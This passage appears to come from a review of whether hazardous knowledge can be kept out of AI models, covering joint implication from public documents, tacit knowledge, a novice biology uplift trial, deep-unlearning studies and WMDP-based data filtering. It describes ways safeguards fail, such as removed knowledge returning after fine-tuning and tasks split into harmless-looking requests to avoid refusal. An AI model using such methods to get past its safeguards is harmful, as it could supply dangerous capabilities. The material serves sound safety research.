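Warren gave two examples of how much depends on the reader. The physicist G. I. Taylor calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine, which many thousands of readers must have seen without learning anything of the kind. But in the late 1930s, French physicists working on nuclear chain reactions overlooked an idea that now seems elementary, and no other nuclear physicist noticed the mistake for about a year. Warren concluded that once someone has learned the basic concepts, the rest may follow easily.

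His two grounds bear differently on the question of what documents can jointly imply. If the article contained correct concepts that nobody had published, Morland must have either inferred them or picked them up in interviews. The case would be a striking example of joint implication if he inferred them, but much less relevant if he learned them in interviews. The court did not need to decide which he had done. The experts also disagreed about what was public. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the bomb, swore that the article's account of how the weapon operates was not in the public literature. Theodore Postol, an expert for the defence, drew on an article that Bethe himself had published.

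Warren thought the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large, sophisticated industry and a group of resourceful scientists. Only five countries had one some 26 years after the first American explosion. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country skip approaches that don't work and build a bomb sooner. He considered delaying such a country valuable enough to justify what was, as far as he knew, the first order of its kind against an American publication.

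The order did not last long. After others independently published similar information, the government dropped its case, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October 1979 (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). The magazine then published the article. The fact that others published the information within months supports the magazine's claim that a diligent person could find it, but the lawsuit had also revealed that there was something to find and roughly where to look.

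Like the Livermore physicists, Morland described a device but did not build one. Both cases are therefore good evidence that people can find, judge and arrange the parts of a dangerous design using mostly public sources, but they don't show whether people could carry out the design.

### What written sources leave out

When James Frank introduced the Livermore briefings, he said that after the Second World War many people had believed the atomic bomb had a secret that could be passed to another country on a few pieces of paper. Stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, he said, but most technical people would think it much harder to transfer the understanding behind them.

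The National Security Archive connects his remark with the work of two sociologists, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who argued in 1995 that nuclear weapons depend on tacit knowledge. They argued that designers acquire judgement from colleagues as well as from books, because senior people review the proposals of junior ones. They concluded that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, the world could in a qualified sense uninvent the bomb, even if every document survived. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has made a related argument that past biological weapons programmes often struggled despite having money and materials, because they lacked hands-on skill and an organisation in which people could share it.

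If these arguments are right, much of the danger lies outside the training corpus. Even if a model could infer a complete procedure from documents in the corpus, that would not enable its user to carry it out. Deleting those documents would therefore matter less than it first appears.

One reply is that the user may already have the skill. The Livermore physicists produced a workable design without senior colleagues to review it, but their doctorates had presumably taught them a good deal that no textbook contains. The need for tacit knowledge is a greater obstacle to a beginner with a model than to a trained chemist or biologist who lacks only one piece of explicit information. A developer can't tell which of them will be asking.

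It is also unclear how much of the skill has to stay tacit. Filmed demonstrations now show some of what people once learned only by working beside a colleague, and machines can do some of the manual work. Experiments can test whether a procedure is too delicate to learn without a teacher, and a recent trial tested a version of this question with more than a hundred beginners.

### Beginners in a laboratory

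*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet, including YouTube and discussion forums, which they could read but not post to. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no safety classifiers to block their questions.

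The trial tested much more of the work of assembling know-how than an exam would. The researchers gave participants an objective for each task but no protocol. They offered no training beyond laboratory safety and a four-hour introduction to language models, which everyone took before being assigned to a group. Participants had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged the results.

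The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). A few beginners with no teacher therefore worked out all three tasks from public sources, and access to a model did not visibly raise the number.

With so few successes, however, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned it expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to succeed. Outside experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. At the success rates that occurred, if models had doubled the odds of success, about nine or ten people in the model group would have succeeded instead of five, and the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the difference.

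The researchers then combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggested that access to language models makes success in a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. An effect much larger than two and a half times is therefore unlikely for these users and models, but the data are compatible with a modest benefit or none. Participants with models did get further before they stopped, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

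The results for the separate tasks do not fit the tacit-knowledge objection very well. Growing cells depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills that beginners should be unable to learn from documents if the objection is right. In the internet group, 55.3% succeeded, many more than the researchers had expected, compared with 68.8% in the model group. This difference fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among participants who attended nearly every session, it was larger and significant, with 79.7% of the model group succeeding against 62.5% of the internet group. The model group also succeeded about six days earlier.

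Models helped least with assembling DNA, although this task depends heavily on written information for choosing the right fragments and materials. The models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Participants who used them submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group did, but their requests were correct about as often. At least part of the failure therefore came from finding and judging the parts, which better models can be expected to do better. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems specialised in biology make significantly fewer errors in analysing sequences.

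Comparisons between tasks are less reliable than comparisons between groups, because participants chose which tasks to attempt, had to finish some before starting others, and had more time for some than for others. As evidence on the other side, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that watching someone do a task conveys things that text does not. But the videos are also public, and filtering a model's training data, however carefully, does not stop a user from watching them.

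During the trial, the internet group came to believe more strongly that a model would have helped them, while the model group became less convinced that theirs was helping. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suspect that beginners cannot recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question, whereas experts can. If so, models should help most with know-how when users already have some, and the need for tacit knowledge is the weakest safeguard against those users.

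The trial left out other parts of the work that make the real undertaking harder. The researchers provided the laboratory, equipment and materials. They also divided the process into tasks, simplified some of them, and did not ask anyone to join the results into one continuous procedure, so the participants had to work out less of the sequence themselves than someone starting alone would. But the participants had eight weeks of half-days and models from 2025, and a determined group could have more time and better models.

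### Can a model rebuild what a developer removed?

The tasks in the trial are routine in biology, so the developers had not removed the know-how that participants needed. The results therefore measure how well models pass on a procedure, not whether a model can work out one that its training data no longer describes. Barez and colleagues address that question most directly, arguing that even after a developer has successfully made a model unlearn a particular chemical synthesis or computer-attack skill, the model may reconstruct it by recombining the harmless knowledge that remains.

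This follows from their view that abilities combining several kinds of knowledge are the hardest to remove, because a method that targets particular data has no obvious way to target a combination. They add that the rebuilt version may differ from the original. A model that has lost one way of making a substance might arrive at another, which could be harder to detect because nobody has thought to look for it.

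The Livermore experiment makes this plausible, since people did something similar with a literature from which the government had tried to keep the essentials. But the paper contains no experiment on the claim, and Barez and colleagues list checking for such reconstruction as an open problem. The Hong trial doesn't provide the missing evidence either.

Barez and colleagues cite several studies in which a model recovered hazardous knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. This took only a little further training, sometimes on harmless data about unrelated subjects. Data on unrelated subjects can't supply the missing steps, so the model must still have had them. When an unlearned model describes a procedure it should have lost, that may therefore show only that the removal was incomplete, not that the model assembled the procedure from harmless sources.

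If a model can reconstruct a dangerous procedure from harmless sources, removing descriptions of that procedure could also weaken the model's other protections. Removing knowledge of security flaws, for instance, might leave a model unable to recognise and avoid them in new situations. Similarly, a model that has never learned what a dangerous procedure looks like might not recognise a request for part of it. A user can divide a task into requests that each look harmless, so that no single answer contains the whole. A model that has lost only the description of the whole could still supply every part, and might be less likely to refuse.

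To measure recombination, researchers would need to train a model from scratch on a corpus that doesn't contain the procedure. They could use a harmless substitute, such as the recipe for an obscure dye, and remove every document that gives the recipe while keeping those on each separate operation. They would then ask the model for the recipe and have someone follow it exactly, because a plausible recipe may not work. That person would have to avoid correcting mistakes from experience, much as the committee at Livermore had to avoid giving hints through facial expressions. Researchers could train a second model on the full corpus to measure how much removing the documents had reduced performance.

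The same experiment would be easier to do with software, because a computer can run a program thousands of times and check whether it works. Manual skill would not affect the result, so any success would have to come from what the model retained and what it learned from its own failed attempts.

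## Removing enough premises that a fact can no longer be deduced

If a model could rebuild the dye recipe from documents on the separate operations, its developer would have to remove some of those documents too. Deciding what to remove is easier when the target is a fact instead of a procedure, because people can write down the rules by which some facts follow from others. A group of researchers took this approach in 2024 and called the goal deep unlearning, meaning that the fact no longer follows from what the model retains. Ordinary unlearning, which they call superficial, aims only to remove the fact itself.

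### Facts, rules and the deductive closure

The group writes each fact as a triplet of a subject, a relation and an object, so (Camila, husband, Xavier) means that Camila's husband is Xavier. A rule derives one triplet from others:

(x, husband, y) and (z, father, y) → (x, child, z)

Suppose a model also knows that Wyatt's father is Xavier. The rule then yields (Camila, child, Wyatt), so removing only that triplet achieves little. The definitions treat every rule as exact, although in a real family Wyatt could be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage.

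Let K be the set of facts a model holds and R the set of rules. Apply every rule to K, add whatever follows, and apply the rules again to the larger set until nothing new appears. The result is the deductive closure, written Ω(K, R). Now let U be all the facts that an unlearning procedure removes, whether or not it was meant to. The procedure deeply unlearns the target k if

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

that is, if k is missing from everything that follows from the remaining facts.

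This is hard because the rules can be applied repeatedly. Suppose the developer removes the facts about who Camila's child and Wyatt's father are, but the model still knows that Wyatt's sister is Ana and that Ana's father is Xavier. One rule restores the fact about Wyatt's father, and the first rule then restores the one about Camila's child. In the group's test data, deeply unlearning a single fact can require removing more than ten facts.

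### Which premises to remove

A developer could meet the definition by removing everything, so the useful question is how little they can remove and still meet it. Suppose a target fact T follows from premises A and B together, from A and C, and from D and E. These three pairs are T's sufficient sets, the smallest groups of premises from which a reader can deduce T. To block T, the developer must remove at least one premise from each pair. A selection that does this is a blocking set.

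The first two pairs share A. Removing A breaks both, but if A stays, B and C must both be removed. Breaking the third pair requires removing D or E. The minimal blocking sets, those with no unnecessary member, are therefore {A, D}, {A, E}, {B, C, D} and {B, C, E}. If the model also stores T directly, T must be removed as well.

All four work equally well, because a conclusion from two premises depends equally on both. In the earlier example of the bridge and the fire engine, hiding either the bridge's weight limit or the engine's weight prevents the inference. A developer would have to choose by how much people would lose without each fact. Every lorry driver needs the bridge's limit, but hardly anyone outside the fire station needs the engine's weight.

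If T follows from any one of m pairs of facts, and no two pairs share a fact, the developer must remove one fact from each pair to block T. This gives 2ᵐ minimal blocking sets of m facts each, so ten pairs give 1,024 sets and thirty give more than a billion. When the pairs overlap, minimal sets can also differ greatly in size. If T follows from A together with any one of twenty other facts, {A} is a minimal blocking set, and so is the set of all twenty others.

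Finding the smallest blocking set is the hitting set problem, which is NP-hard even when every sufficient set is a pair. No known method solves all large cases quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The problem is no easier when each fact has a weight and the goal is to find the blocking set with the lowest total weight. But it is easy to check a proposed set by removing it and computing the closure.

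A good answer is also much easier to find than the best one. When the sufficient sets are pairs, a developer can remove both members of any intact pair and repeat until none is left. This removes at most twice as many facts as necessary, because every blocking set must contain at least one member of each removed pair. The bigger practical difficulty is probably that the developer needs a complete list of sufficient sets, since T can still be deduced if an unlisted set remains intact.

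### Searching for minimal sets

When someone has written down all the facts and rules, a program can find minimal sets. The 2024 group's search works as follows:

1. Put the target in the set of facts to remove.
2. For each fact in the set, find every way in which the rules could produce it from facts in the closure. Wherever none of the premises is in the set yet, add one of them at random.
3. When nothing is left to add, keep only the facts that the model actually held, and drop those that merely followed from others.
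4. Go through the remaining facts and put back each one whose return does not make the target deducible.
5. Start again with different random choices, and collect the different results.

In the example, step 2 might pick B to break the pair {A, B}, then A to break {A, C}, then D. Step 4 restores B, because removing A already breaks both pairs, and leaves {T, A, D}. For more than half of the facts in the group's data, the search found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets.

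The group used these sets to score unlearning. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the procedure has removed, for whichever minimal set M gives the highest share:

Recall = max over M of |U ∩ M| / |M|

Accuracy is the share of the other facts that the model has kept. With M* as the minimal set that gave the recall, this is

Accuracy = |(K \ M*) \ U| / |K \ M*|

Suppose a model holds T, the five premises and 14 unrelated facts, and a procedure removes T, A and three of the unrelated facts. It has removed two of the three members of {T, A, D}, so its recall is 67%. It has kept 14 of the 17 facts outside that set, so its accuracy is 82%.

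T still follows from D and E here, and the target can still be deduced whenever recall is below 100%. If a removal did block the target, one could put back the unnecessary facts one at a time until a minimal set remained. The procedure would have removed all of that set, so recall would be 100%. The only exception is when the random search misses that set, which makes the measured recall too low. A recall of 80% therefore doesn't mean that the model has mostly forgotten the target.

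### Invented families

The researchers invented the facts so that they would know exactly which ones a model held. Their dataset contains 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts (a birth year, a birthplace and a job for each person) and 48 rules. It is fairly realistic, in that most children were born in the same state as a parent and people's jobs suit their time. The researchers then fine-tuned four models of up to 8 billion parameters, GPT-2 XL, Phi-1.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3, until the models had memorised the whole dataset.

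They picked 55 family relationships as targets and tried to unlearn them one at a time with four methods. Two were gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation, a similar method that limits how far the model drifts from the original. The other two first train a copy of the model to overfit the target. One, called task vectors, then subtracts the resulting change in the parameters. The other, named "Who's Harry Potter" after its first use, lowers the probability of the words that the overfitted copy favours. They varied how strongly each method acted to see how much accuracy the model lost as recall rose.

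No method reached 80% recall while keeping 80% of the other facts, on any model. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 came closest, keeping 77% of the other facts at that recall. On Llama 3 it kept 72%, and negative preference optimisation kept 74%. The Harry Potter method kept between 7% and 21%. Removing one fact and most of its support therefore erased more than a fifth of everything else the model had learned from the dataset. Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone with little damage.

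This is weaker evidence against deep unlearning than it may seem, because the methods trained only on the target fact. They had no information about which premises to remove, so they could raise recall only by unlearning so aggressively that they also removed neighbouring facts. Consistent with this, gradient ascent on the two Llama models kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships, which are closer to the targets. The experiment shows that unlearning a fact more aggressively is a poor way to remove its premises, but it did not test what happens when a developer first chooses a blocking set and then unlearns every fact in it.

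The larger models did better by about ten percentage points or more with the three more successful methods. The researchers suggest that larger models better capture how facts are connected, which would help unlearning spread to the right facts.

A later version of the work added a measure of how often deep unlearning succeeds and MQuAKE, a collection of real-world facts in which each deduction takes one step. The methods still either failed to unlearn deeply or removed too many unrelated facts.

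### Cutting the routes between characters

Facts in a real model are connected, and the model holds them with varying confidence. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) therefore represented a model's knowledge as a graph, with a score for the model's confidence in each fact, and warned that facts presumed forgotten may persist through others that correlate with them. Wang, Niu and colleagues built on this in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (September 2026) with a method that chooses a blocking set before it unlearns anything.

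The test case is the Harry Potter novels, which large models mostly know from pretraining. A model that forgets that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still infer it from the fact that both are children of Arthur and Molly. The method, DUMIC, first looks for such chains of facts by questioning the model about Ron, then about everyone it mentions, and so on until it reaches Ginny. It also searches the model's internal activations for names missing from its answers. A second model judges whether each chain supports the target fact, and the method discards chains that contain a fact the first model doesn't know.

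To choose the blocking set, the researchers treat each fact as a line between two characters, weighted by the model's confidence in that fact. Every route from Ron to Ginny is then a path, and the method blocks them all by removing the set of lines with the lowest total weight, which favors removing facts in which the model has low confidence. This is the minimum cut problem, which computers can solve quickly even for large graphs. It is much easier than the general problem because every route here is a chain of facts. Conclusions reached by eliminating alternatives, or by combining several facts about the same person, don't form such chains.

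The group unlearned 100 facts from two open models, Qwen3.5 (27 billion parameters) and Gemma 4 (31 billion), and compared three forget sets. The first contained only the targets, the second also contained all the supporting facts found, and the third contained the targets and the cut. The route score in the table measures how far unlearning broke the routes to a target. A route scores 1 if the model now gets any fact on it wrong, and otherwise scores the relative fall in the model's confidence in the weakest fact. The last column is the share of questions about neighbouring facts that the model still answers as before. The results are for unlearning by gradient ascent.

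| Model | Forget set | Facts | Route score | Neighbours unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Targets only | 100 | 0.80 | 89% |
| Qwen3.5 | All support | 616 | 0.96 | 71% |
| Qwen3.5 | Cut | 236 | 0.93 | 75% |
| Gemma 4 | Targets only | 100 | 0.55 | 89% |
| Gemma 4 | All support | 639 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Gemma 4 | Cut | 232 | 0.69 | 91% |

After allowing for overlap, removing 136 supporting facts was enough to break the more than 2,600 routes that the search had found to 100 targets in Qwen. Many routes evidently run through the same few facts. Gemma's perfect score in the fifth row means very little, since a model that answers everything wrong would also get a perfect score. That version of Gemma also scored zero on a separate test of reasoning.

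Some of the improvement comes from training longer on more examples, whatever they contain. When Wang and colleagues expanded the targets-only set for Qwen to 236 examples, its route score rose from 0.80 to 0.87, compared with 0.93 for the cut. Across five unlearning methods, the cut scored 0.03 to 0.17 higher than the expanded set, but the cut always changed more of the answers about neighbouring facts.

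A larger problem is that the route score is an average, but under the definition of deep unlearning a single intact route is enough to recover the target. The researchers' reference graph, built from the text of the novels, contains about 32 routes per target that Qwen knows. If every route were either broken or untouched, a score of 0.93 would leave about two intact for a typical target. The score also measures how many premises the model has lost without asking it to work out the target, so a test that let the model reason in writing might give a different result.

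The search also missed some routes. It found 2,618 in Qwen, compared with 3,197 from the reference graph, and at least one for 96% of the targets in Qwen and 93% in Gemma. Without reading the activations, it reached only 76% of Gemma's targets. The results also got worse with more targets. On Qwen, the average score over the five methods fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200, which is still a small number compared with the facts in any field of science. The researchers think the search may find fewer of the routes to the additional targets.

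### Premises that a model still uses

Both projects assume that a premise is gone when the model can no longer answer a question about it. Qian, Zhang and colleagues give reason to doubt this in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, a benchmark from August 2026. They unlearned single facts and then asked questions that use those facts as intermediate steps. For example, if the forgotten fact is that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, they ask on which continent he held citizenship, without mentioning France.

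They wrote such questions for six forms of inference: chaining two facts, applying a general rule to a case, transferring a property from one name of a thing to another, finding what two descriptions have in common, ruling out alternatives, and inferring that a premise is false because its consequence is false. Their measure, forget quality, is the relative fall in correct answers, so 100% means the model no longer answers any such question correctly and 0% means it answers as many correctly as before.

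The results for six unlearning methods on three open models varied widely with the form of the question. Task vectors reduced Llama 3.1's correct answers by 59% on direct questions and 64% on chained questions, but by only 28% on backward questions. Gradient ascent on the same model reduced correct answers by 72% on direct questions and 33% on elimination questions. A method that intervenes on the model's attention to particular words increased accuracy on rule-based questions by 55%.

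Elimination resisted gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation and task vectors on all three models. This could mean the models use the fact in a form these methods do not reach. But a question that relies on eliminating alternatives has to suggest what they are, so a model that had lost the fact might still guess right fairly often, and the measure doesn't correct for guessing. The question about Louis Joseph has a similar weakness, since his name alone suggests Europe. A model wrote the questions and other models checked them, which Qian and colleagues acknowledge may have introduced shortcuts.

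The test checks whether a model can still use a forgotten premise to reach its consequence, whereas deep unlearning is about whether a model can recover a forgotten conclusion from the premises that remain. This matters because a blocking set works only if the model has really lost the premises in it. If a model can't name Louis Joseph's country but can still use it to find his continent, it may also be able to use it to reach a more dangerous conclusion. Tests of whether a premise is gone should therefore include questions that depend on it.

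### Secrets in an assistant's memory

All these experiments mix the problem of choosing the right premises with the problem of getting a model to forget them. Only the first problem remains in the long-term memory of assistants that store past conversations as text and search them when needed. Deleting a stored message removes it, so if a secret can still be recovered, the cause must be the choice of which messages to delete.

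Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MEMCUT*, published in October, test this case. They designed 456 secrets and embedded them in 15 long fictional conversations, each about 2,900 messages long and covering one to three months of work and family life. For each secret they marked the messages that disclose it, the roughly eight messages that support it without stating it, and every minimal combination of those eight that implies it. There are about 16 such combinations per secret. If D is the set of disclosing messages and 𝒮 the collection of sufficient sets, a deletion X makes the secret underivable when

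D ⊆ X and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every S in 𝒮

The deletion must cover every disclosure and contain at least one member of each sufficient set. A set that meets the second condition is a blocking set, which the researchers call a cut.

The supporting messages closely fit the definition of joint implication. When the researchers gave a model only the most revealing supporting message and asked a four-choice question about the secret, it never recovered the answer. With all the supporting messages, it recovered the answer for 96 to 99% of the secrets.

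One secret is that a company hired a firm owned by the wife of its finance chief. A reader needs four links to deduce it: the hiring, the firm's ownership, the marriage and the husband's position. Two messages support each link, and one from each pair is enough, so 2⁴ = 16 combinations of messages reveal the secret. To block the inference, someone must delete both messages for any one link, and there are only four ways to do that. This is the reverse of the earlier case of separate pairs, which had few routes to the conclusion and many ways to block them.

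Blocking a secret takes three deletions on average, and none of the 456 secrets needs more than five. Because these numbers are small, the exact smallest set of deletions could be calculated for every secret, and two different algorithms always gave the same answer. The problem is hard in theory, but that doesn't matter when a person has already listed all the combinations of premises that reveal the secret.

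They then tested how well an assistant does without the list, trying five memory designs with four language models and three ways of deleting. To measure what remained, they gave the model every surviving message relevant to the secret, or the memory's summaries of it, and asked the same question.

- Deleting only the disclosure left 85 to 99% of the secrets recoverable.
- Deleting ten more messages, those that the memory's own search ranked closest to the user's request, left 48 to 86%.
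- Letting a language model choose the ten from the search's top twenty left 39 to 76%.

Ten deletions would have been enough to remove all the supporting messages for any secret. The main reason for failure was that the twenty candidates held only about half of them, because other messages looked more like the request. Deleting all twenty candidates improved matters by at most 6.5 percentage points over choosing ten, whereas letting the model choose ten from sixty candidates lowered recovery by 12.5 to 23.9 points. (The researchers ran these comparisons on about a third of the secrets.)

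The hardest secrets were chains like the one about the finance chief's wife, although breaking them requires removing the fewest messages on average, 2.7. The messages in a chain name the people and firms but share little of the request's wording. In this example, the supporting messages ranked between 3rd and 141st in similarity to the request. A filter that scores documents by their resemblance to a hazard would presumably have the same trouble, because a premise from a neighbouring subject may not mention the hazard.

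Asking the assistant directly made the deletions look much more effective than they were. In the simplest memory design, which stores every message unchanged, the assistant revealed only 8 to 11% of the secrets in ordinary use after the guided deletions, even though the stored messages were still enough to recover 41 to 46%. Its search had not retrieved the necessary messages for that question, but a different question might have.

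Zhang and colleagues note that their three ways of deleting reuse the assistants' existing parts, and that a method built for erasure might do better. In their example, every supporting message mentions someone named in the request, so following the names of people and firms from one message to the next could find enough messages to delete that the secret can no longer be deduced. The secrets are fictional and the researchers designed the supporting messages, so the results do not measure how often real conversations contain messages that would reveal a deleted secret.

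### Open-ended rules

Family relationships are about the best case for deep unlearning, because a short list of rules covers them. Forty-eight rules were enough to define the closure of the invented families, and nobody could add another without changing the meaning of words such as "aunt". Scientific reasoning has no comparable list. A chemist may infer a compound's properties from an equation, from a similar compound, from a rule of thumb with known exceptions, or by ruling out other explanations. Each of these counts as a rule for deep unlearning, and researchers keep finding new ones.

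A blocking set can fail if the list of rules used to compute it is incomplete, because the closure depends on those rules. Suppose a developer removes A and D in the earlier example, but A also follows from two retained facts, F and G, by a rule nobody had listed. Anyone who applies that rule can recover A and then deduce T from A and B. Removing more facts might have prevented this, but the developer could not have learned from the original calculation that this was necessary, and might not have learned it from testing a weaker model.

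In principle, a developer could treat the rules as premises and remove one. That works in a family tree, where a model that has never learned what "father" means can deduce little from the triplets. In science, the rules that support a dangerous conclusion, such as conservation of mass, tend to support everything else too.

Scientific rules also tend to make their conclusions likely, not certain, but the closure can only include a fact or leave it out. An uncertain conclusion can still be useful to someone who can test it, so a developer would have to block weak routes to a dangerous conclusion as well as strong ones, and there are many more weak ones. Removing a few premises also achieves little when the evidence consists of many small hints.

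No one has a complete list of the facts a model has learned from real documents. The researchers who invented the families knew everything they had taught the models, and Zhang and colleagues wrote the evidence themselves. DUMIC has to find out what the model knows by questioning it, and the reference graph for just seven novels has 4,122 facts about 1,862 people, places and things. The published literature on a single disease would be many times larger, and its authors disagree about much of it.

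### One fact in thousands of documents

Developers remove premises by deleting documents, and a single premise may appear in thousands of them. Suppose a conclusion follows from two premises, one stated in 1,000 documents and the other in 200. Any document from the first group combined with any from the second is a sufficient set, so there are 200,000 sufficient sets. The conclusion can still be deduced if even one document from each group remains, so the only two minimal blocking sets are all 1,000 documents in the first group and all 200 in the second.

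Additional premises make the conclusion easier to block. If it also requires a third premise that appears in only 15 documents, the number of document sets that suffice to deduce it rises to three million, but deleting those 15 documents breaks all of them. The developer therefore deletes the fewest documents by removing the rarest premise on each route, such as a measurement that only a few papers report, and keeping the textbook facts. This probably also does the least damage to the model's other knowledge, though specialists who need that measurement may lose the most.

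The rarest premise may be the hardest to recognise, and a filter has to find nearly all the documents that state it. A filter that catches 95% of the 200 documents leaves ten. That may be too few for a model to learn the premise, since models remember facts better when they see them more often. Deletion may therefore work even if the filter misses a few documents, although the formal definition doesn't allow for this. This margin for error disappears if the model can search the web, because it then needs to find only one page that states the premise.

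A model can also deduce a removed premise from documents that don't state it. If documents name Ana's father and say that she is Wyatt's sister, the model can deduce who Wyatt's father is. Similarly, a few papers on related compounds may let a model estimate the missing measurement. The developer would then need a blocking set for the premise as well as for the conclusion, and perhaps for the premises it is deduced from.

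Removing a document also removes everything in it besides the premise. In the experiments on families and on Harry Potter, the forget set consisted of isolated sentences or questions, each about one fact, so other facts were at risk only if the training disturbed them by accident. A paper that reports the critical measurement may also contain forty others and the method that produced them. Removing only the relevant passage would reduce the loss, but somebody would first have to identify that passage for every route and every hazard. A developer who cannot do that may prefer to remove the premises' whole subject.

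## Removing a whole field of knowledge instead of single documents

A developer who cannot list every route to a dangerous conclusion can still try to block them all by removing the whole field of knowledge around it. For the freight company's depot, this would mean deleting the distance tables for every depot in every country, and probably most other writing about the company's warehouses. Nearly all of those pages have nothing to do with Lisbon, but by deleting them all, the developer avoids having to know which tables combine with which. The approach works if every route has at least one premise inside the deleted field, because the field then contains a blocking set. It fails if some route lies wholly outside the field, for instance if local newspapers mention lorries on their way to Depot 17.

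Training a model on the rest of the corpus tests whether the deleted field was wide enough. If the model can still answer questions about the deleted subject, either the filter missed some documents or the model inferred the answers from text the filter correctly kept. If the model scores no better than chance, probably neither happened, at least for those questions.

### Papers close to the hazard

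Nathaniel Li and colleagues published the WMDP test questions in 2024, along with collections of papers for removing a field in this way. Experts wrote the biology questions about knowledge closely related to the hazard, such as laboratory techniques with both peaceful and hostile uses, rather than about how to make a weapon. Lee, Han and Yun report in *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) that the experts also removed operationally sensitive information before release. Making the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000.

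*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the two sets of biology papers. The forget set contains 24,453 papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, including those behind the questions. The retain set contains 66,360 papers on general biology, which Li's group selected partly by excluding keywords from the topics of the questions. The forget papers are ordinary scientific publications, and most contain nothing that a filter for weapon instructions is meant to flag. A developer who removes them gives up harmless material in the hope that a model without the knowledge surrounding a hazard will also lack the hazardous knowledge.

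The WMDP Benchmark provides its papers for unlearning, but a low score after unlearning is ambiguous because the model may still know the material and only have stopped answering. Leaving the papers out of training avoids this ambiguity, because the model never learns anything from them.

### A filter that deletes one document in twelve

O'Brien and colleagues trained such models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 500 billion tokens of web pages, followed by a final stage of 50 billion tokens with more scientific papers and worked questions. The filter had two stages:

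1. A word list. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 of the WMDP forget papers, and the researchers kept only those that appear mostly or fairly often in such papers and not throughout biology. The program flags any document that contains at least two of the resulting 6,178 terms.
2. A classifier. A small language model, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, scores the content of each flagged document and rescues those it rates as harmless.

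The list contains many virus names, but a random sample of it also includes "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "hematopoiesis" (the formation of blood cells). The stronger version of the filter used the list alone and deleted 8.42% of the documents in the main stage, or about 35 million, and 9.36% in the final stage. The weaker version used the classifier in the final stage to keep some of the documents flagged by the list, which reduced the share deleted there to 4.96%.

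These filters remove far more than the target subject. In a test on labelled documents, the word list caught 98% of those on the subject, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were actually about it. The researchers also set the classifier's threshold low, so that it removed even doubtful documents. With an ordinary threshold, the two stages together deleted only 0.94% of the main corpus, about a ninth as much as the word list alone. A hint therefore probably disappeared along with the field if its document used the field's vocabulary.

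### What the filtered models could still answer

Each WMDP question offers four answers, so guessing scores 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. Three larger models that saw the answers without the question scored between 50 and 55%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore set aside the 405 biology questions that all three models got right this way, and scored the other 868 separately. They also ran a test in which the model never sees the options together. They measured the probability the model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question, and counted the most probable answer as its choice.

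| Test | No filter | Stronger filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All biology questions | 53% | 40% | 41% |
| The 405 guessable questions | 73% | 49% | 57% |
| The other 868 questions | 43% | 35% | 34% |
| Options not shown | 36% | 24% | 27% |
| Average of four tests of general ability | 56% | 56% | 58% |

The filtered models scored at chance only when they couldn't see the answer options. On the 868 harder questions, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance and the filtered ones 9 or 10 points above, much more than luck would produce over so many questions.

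The researchers suspect that the models had learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests. They had added rewritten papers full of false biology to the training data, expecting this to mislead the filtered models, but it often raised the models' scores. False claims can't teach a model the right answers, so the models had probably become better at exploiting patterns in the questions.

But a model that knows general biology can also rule out implausible answers, and so reach a conclusion that no remaining document states. One of the guessable questions asks which kind of immune response partly protected mice against one strain of flu after exposure to another. Someone with a textbook knowledge of immunology could probably pick the answer. It makes sense to set guessable questions aside when measuring what a model remembers, but the filtered models got about half of them right, and some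 of the answers may follow from ordinary biology.

The result without answer options is cleaner, but the unfiltered model was only 11 points above chance. Other open models of about the same size, trained on far more text, scored up to 50% on that test. If O'Brien and colleagues had filtered the data for one of those, it would have been better able to work out the missing facts. But they found that extra practice with multiple-choice questions raised the filtered and unfiltered models' scores by about the same two points, so the filtered models weren't just unfamiliar with the format.

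### Adding the knowledge back

Methods that unlearn or suppress knowledge after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training. Models trained on filtered data resisted fine-tuning on the WMDP forget papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens.

The researchers also fine-tuned the models on text unrelated to biology, which cannot supply missing facts. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations when it processes harmful text, so those models must still have had the knowledge. The filtered models' scores did not change, which is good evidence that they had never learned the material.

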